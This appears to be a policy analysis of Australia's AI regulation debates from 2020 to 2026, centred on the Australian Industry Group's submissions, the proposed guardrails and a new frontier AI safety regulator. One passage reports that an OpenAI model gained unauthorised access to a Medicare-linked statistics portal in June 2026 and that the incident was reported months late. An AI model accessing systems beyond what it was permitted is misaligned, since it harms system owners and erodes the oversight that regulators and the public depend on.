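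The Human Technology Institute and CHOICE both proposed an AI Commissioner, but with very different roles. The Institute's would mainly advise, while CHOICE's would enforce a new Act and could sit inside an existing regulator such as the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. CHOICE also wanted a separate digital ombudsman, so that people wouldn't have to work out whether their complaint was about privacy, discrimination or consumer law.

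The Tech Council of Australia argued that a single AI regulator would concentrate expertise and leave other agencies without it. This is a real risk, since the Therapeutic Goods Administration would still need people who understand AI in medical devices. But spreading experts across every regulator is difficult when there aren't many to hire. Communications Alliance thought closer cooperation between existing regulators wouldn't be enough. It proposed a unit that would be as independent of the government as possible, partly so that businesses would talk to it more openly.

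In 2020, Ai Group proposed a coordinating forum or body, which is closer to the ideas of the Tech Council and Communications Alliance than to ACCI's preference for existing agencies. CHOICE proposed a commissioner to enforce an AI Act. This might have met Ai Group's condition that a new regulator not duplicate an existing one, but only if Ai Group had first accepted the case for the Act.

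## From mandatory guardrails to a proposed AI regulator, 2024 to 2026

The government published its interim response to the 2023 consultation on 17 January 2024. It concluded that existing law probably did not do enough about the known risks of AI, particularly to prevent harm before it happened. Respondents had named at least ten areas of legislation that might need amending. But the government also thought many uses of AI carried too little risk to need a regulatory response, and wanted businesses to continue with those largely unimpeded.

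The government promised to consider mandatory guardrails, or binding duties, for companies that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. It did not decide whether to amend existing laws or pass new AI-specific ones, and in the meantime it would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard. Most business groups had wanted the government to look for gaps in existing law before passing any new law, and it had now found a gap.

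### The 2024 proposals paper

On 5 September 2024 the department released a proposals paper with ten guardrails and gave the public four weeks to respond. The department proposed to identify high-risk uses by principles instead of a fixed list. A company would consider a use's effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, its effects on groups and on society, and how severe and widespread those effects might be. Hiring software would probably have counted as high-risk. All general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would have been included.

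The paper had three options for making the guardrails law:

- Option 1 was to write them into existing laws, one area at a time. Parliament might amend employment law so that a manufacturer had to use tested hiring software.
- Option 2 was a framework law, which would define the guardrails and high-risk AI once. Parliament would then amend other laws to apply the definitions, and existing regulators would enforce them.
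- Option 3 was a standalone AI Act for the whole economy, possibly with its own regulator.

All three options, including the first, would have created AI-specific law.

### Ai Group's answer

In its submission of 4 October 2024, Ai Group recommended "a blend of Option 1 and Option 2". It thought a framework would make amending the various laws more consistent and efficient, but that some areas, particularly workplace relations, needed their own approach. It did not explain how the blend would work or discuss Option 3.

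The submission also did not argue that existing law was enough or repeat Ai Group's earlier demand for proof of a problem. That may be because the government had already decided there was a problem and was asking mostly about the form of the rules, so Ai Group had little to gain by disputing the need for them.

Ai Group supported most of the guardrails with conditions, many of them about SMEs.

| Guardrail | Ai Group's response |
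|---|---|
| Accountability | Agreed, if requirements scale with company size |
| Risk management | Called it critical; wanted government templates |
| Data quality and origin | Supported it; wanted achievable guidance on bias, consistent with other data rules |
| Testing and monitoring | Called it vital; objected to long-running monitoring duties |
| Human oversight | No separate comment |
| Telling people about AI | Supported it; wanted simple labels and allowance for emergencies |
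| Challenging decisions | Supported complaint channels where no human oversees the decision |
| Sharing information between developers and deployers | No separate comment, but raised confidentiality |
| Record keeping | Called it necessary; wanted guidance on what to keep and for how long |
| Conformity assessment (checking that a system complies) | Supported it; wanted certification in tiers based on company size |

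The right to challenge a decision matters most to a job applicant rejected by hiring software. Ai Group wanted the law to require clear and accessible ways to complain and seek redress, a real concession from an employer association. But it mentioned only decisions made without human oversight. If a manager glances at the software's ranking and approves it without looking at the person's application, the employer could still say that a human oversaw the decision.

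Ai Group objected that monitoring would tie two companies together for longer than a sale normally does, which it thought would make it harder for small firms to start building AI. This is a reasonable concern for a start-up with a dozen customers. But a factory might want the longer relationship, because it would depend on the vendor to find faults. Like Ai Group's 2020 argument about investment, this objection suits companies that build AI better than those that only use it.

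### Grading risk like fire danger

Ai Group objected to treating AI risk as "a binary proposition", with every high-risk use assumed to be equally catastrophic. It suggested modelling risk communication on Australia's fire danger ratings, which have four levels, from moderate to catastrophic, each with advice about what to do.

The department's 2023 draft, which had three tiers, was closer to this. The 2024 version had a single threshold, so a hiring tool just above it could face the same ten guardrails as a surgical robot. More levels might give the hiring tool lighter duties, but they might also extend some duties to uses below the threshold. Ai Group did not say whether it would accept that.

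The analogy has limits. Fire agencies calculate a rating from weather and the state of the vegetation, and they can compare it with a long record of fires. Nobody has a similar index for hiring software, whose risk depends on the training data and on how much weight each employer gives the rankings. People can also act on a fire rating, for example by leaving the area, while a job applicant who learns that the software is rated "high" still has to apply through it.

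Ai Group accepted that general-purpose models could be high-risk because their dangers are hard to foresee. But it wanted the government to specify indicators, such as technical capabilities, because a model with few capabilities could still be used in many industries. A program that reads dates from scanned invoices might be an example.

### Small firms and trade secrets

Ai Group thought SMEs might have to hire compliance staff or consultants with money they would otherwise spend on research or expansion. It asked for grants or subsidies, simpler procedures with templates and checklists, a phased start and a task force to consult small firms, but not for a blanket exemption.

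These requests conflict slightly with a risk-based approach. If a 15-person factory and a large manufacturer buy the same hiring software, the factory's small size does not reduce the harm to an applicant it rejects. Templates and subsidies avoid this problem because they lower the cost of testing without reducing the amount of testing, but lighter certification for small companies might not.

The benefits listed in the submission include a possible competitive advantage for SMEs that comply early, although Ai Group had also warned that compliance would put SMEs at a competitive disadvantage. Both could happen to different firms, but Ai Group did not estimate either effect.

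Ai Group was also ambivalent about sharing test results. It proposed a central repository for test results and significant incidents, to reduce the burden on individual companies, but later in the same submission warned that sharing detailed test data could expose proprietary information to competitors. It wanted standard confidentiality agreements that would let others use the data only for regulatory compliance. These agreements would protect trade secrets but, like the closed sandbox Ai Group suggested in 2020, could keep a flaw hidden from other businesses. A repository could publish the flaw without publishing the model, which would protect most of the information Ai Group was worried about exposing.

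### The workplace exception

Ai Group treated workplace relations separately because employers already work under a complicated set of laws, industrial awards and agreements. It said the rights and obligations these create depended on one another and generally reflected a careful balance between the interests of industry and workers. A general AI law might upset that balance in ways its drafters didn't foresee.

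Ai Group did not say whether a "specific approach" meant AI duties written to suit workplaces or very few new duties. Its description of workplace regulation as "exceptionally prescriptive and complicated" suggests it wanted little more of it. The ambiguity affects how to read its support for a framework law, because a typical member is perhaps most likely to encounter high-risk AI when hiring, rostering or monitoring staff. If Ai Group meant very few new duties, the law it supported might have placed little extra burden on many members.

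Ai Group also used the submission to play down fears about jobs. In its 2024 survey, 62% of businesses expected AI embedded in their operations to have no net effect on headcount, while 15% expected an increase and 23% a decrease. Ai Group was right that "most businesses" expected no change, but about three in five of those that did expect a change expected to employ fewer people. The percentages count businesses, not workers, so they don't measure whether total employment would fall.

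### How the guardrails lapsed

That November, a Senate committee took a stronger position. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), it recommended dedicated legislation for the whole economy, in line with Option 3. It also wanted a principles-based definition of high-risk AI, with a list of examples that included general-purpose models.

The government did not follow the committee's advice. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until regulators had finished checking existing law for gaps. It thought AI-specific rules should be used only for harms that neither existing law nor new technology-neutral law could deal with.

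In Ai Group's release *AI adoption will drive productivity*, which promoted case studies of six companies using AI, chief executive Innes Willox welcomed the Commission's conclusion that governments should regulate behaviour, not technology. He said that misrepresenting a product was illegal "whether you're using a fax machine or AI tools".

The fax machine example works well for misleading advertising, because a customer can usually compare the claim with the product. Willox also listed discrimination as something the law already covered, but the example works less well there because a rejected applicant would struggle to prove discrimination.

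The Human Technology Institute disagreed with the Commission's approach. It argued in its *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* that proactive and proportionate regulation would support productivity, and that merely taking rules from other countries would not serve Australia well.

Ai Group's strongest language in 2025 was about a different proposal, from the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU). Before the government's economic roundtable in August, the ACTU called for unions to have a formal role in how employers introduced AI. In Ai Group's *ACTU demand for union-led AI regulatory regime would stifle innovation, undermine productivity*, Willox called this "a stalking horse" for increasing union power. He also rejected using government purchasing to reward businesses that made deals with unions about AI. He said worker involvement would be useful in some cases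 but not feasible or even desirable in others.

The dispute was as much about who controls decisions at work as about AI. An employer association would probably have objected to unions having a similar role in buying equipment such as forklifts. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of Ai Group's attitude to measures such as a duty on vendors to test their software for bias.

Ai Group also opposed a recommendation by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government advisory agency, that the government lead a centralised "stewardship" of the move to AI. In a joint statement with ACCI, the Business Council and a small business council, Ai Group rejected this as overregulation but welcomed the agency's approach to developing AI skills.

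On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, which set aside the mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing law. According to the news report *Australian govt releases national AI plan*, a new AI Safety Institute would evaluate emerging capabilities from 2026. The Institute could advise regulators but was not a regulator.

Willox welcomed the plan. In Ai Group's *The pragmatic and impactful National AI Plan should help drive productivity*, he said the government "shares our view" that existing technology-neutral law was robust enough to protect people from the "perceived dangers of AI". That is hard to reconcile with the October 2024 submission, in which Ai Group recommended two ways of making the guardrails law and did not claim that existing law was sufficient. Ai Group may have held this view all along and been negotiating over a law it expected to pass, or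 it may have changed its mind once the government did.

Businesses had also waited 15 months to find out what would happen to the guardrails. In August 2024, Ai Group had published a survey of 182 businesses, *Workforce and regulatory upgrades needed to drive tech uptake in industry*, and had asked for regulatory certainty for businesses adopting AI. The government can provide certainty either by passing a law or by deciding not to, provided it does not change its position again.

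### The prime minister takes over

The government tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than a year after the final report. In the response, the Australian Government (2026) described AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Three and a half months later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation after all.

The July plan was mostly about infrastructure and copyright. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese (2026) promised "Australian Standards for AI". These would be binding law, unlike the voluntary specifications that Standards Australia publishes. Large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and minimise their water use. The law would also protect artists and journalists from companies that trained AI on their work without permission.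 Albanese said the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because that could drive investment away.

An Office of AI in his department would coordinate the design of the standards, and the government aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described the announcement as a significant change of policy, which it was, since the government had decided against mandatory guardrails only seven months earlier. But the July plan had little in common with the guardrails, which would have required someone to test the manufacturer's hiring software. The plan would mainly have affected the data centre the software ran in.

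Ai Group called coordination from the prime minister's department "sensible" because AI affected so many parts of the economy. This fits its 2020 proposal for a national coordinating body. Willox did not reject the proposed legislation, but he asked the government to say quickly whether it would use a "heavy or hidden hand" in regulation, and warned that over-regulation would reduce Australia's competitiveness. He also said data centre investors would go elsewhere if they did not feel welcome, but that operators needed to show wider benefits to the community.

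### The Medicare breach and the proposed regulator

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. OpenAI reported this to the government in September through a generic public inbox, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the effect on government systems was minor but the delay was unacceptable.

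Parliament had already set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) described the committee's creation to business clients as a new chance to influence the rules. In early advice to Albanese in October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

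On 10 November Albanese announced that the AI standards legislation would also cover safety and security. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the new duties would apply to "frontier" AI companies operating in Australia, meaning those that develop the most advanced models. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and mitigate major risks, according to So. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that failed to comply, but only after Parliament passes the legislation.

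These duties are specific to AI and stricter than anything Ai Group had recommended for developers, but they would apply to only a handful of companies. The manufacturer would have no new obligations as a user of hiring software, and neither would the vendor unless it also developed a frontier model. The rules would therefore do little for the rejected applicant. They might help if a frontier company's independent evaluators looked for bias, but the government justified them on cyber security grounds.

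Searches found no Ai Group submission to the joint committee and no statement by it on the regulator. Ai Group's website listed ten media releases from 27 October to 19 November, one of which mentioned AI in its title. That release, "We need to help businesses embrace artificial intelligence to boost productivity", was issued two days after Albanese's announcement. The emphasis on adoption is familiar, but the title alone doesn't show whether Ai Group supported the regulator, opposed it or said nothing about it. Its members have less at stake in the regulator than they had in the guardrails.

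ACCI did appear before the committee. It is the business lobby in the title of The Queenslander's *Business lobby looks beyond the hype and risks of AI* (2026), an October story by the news agency AAP. ACCI wanted the conversation to move from risks to how businesses could use AI to compete. It said businesses needed practical guidance for their own industries, better data literacy and more awareness of cyber security.

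The unions wanted a regulator before Albanese proposed one. Melissa Donnelly, the ACTU's secretary, called in September for a licensing regime as well. Donnelly (2026) argued in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* that an effective regulator was overdue. The ACTU said in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* that the Medicare breach showed AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

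The breach is good evidence for that claim, at least about reporting incidents, since the government did not learn of it for three months. The ACTU also pointed to job losses, including 850 that Qantas announced the same day as it increased its use of AI. But the duties in the November announcement do not cover job cuts. The unions said they also wanted protection from companies that used AI to cut jobs or intensify work, and those are the rules Ai Group would be most likely to fight.

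The joint committee's final report in November addressed some of this and made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported the safety regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It found that SMEs wanted to use AI more but lacked the capacity and money, much as Ai Group had been saying since 2020. It recommended awareness campaigns and help for these businesses.

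The committee also heard that workers often felt management had imposed AI on them. It recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation before a workplace adopts an AI tool. This recommendation is much milder than the union role that Willox attacked in 2025, and employers could still ignore the encouragement. The government had not responded to the recommendations when Dynamic Business reported them on 24 November.
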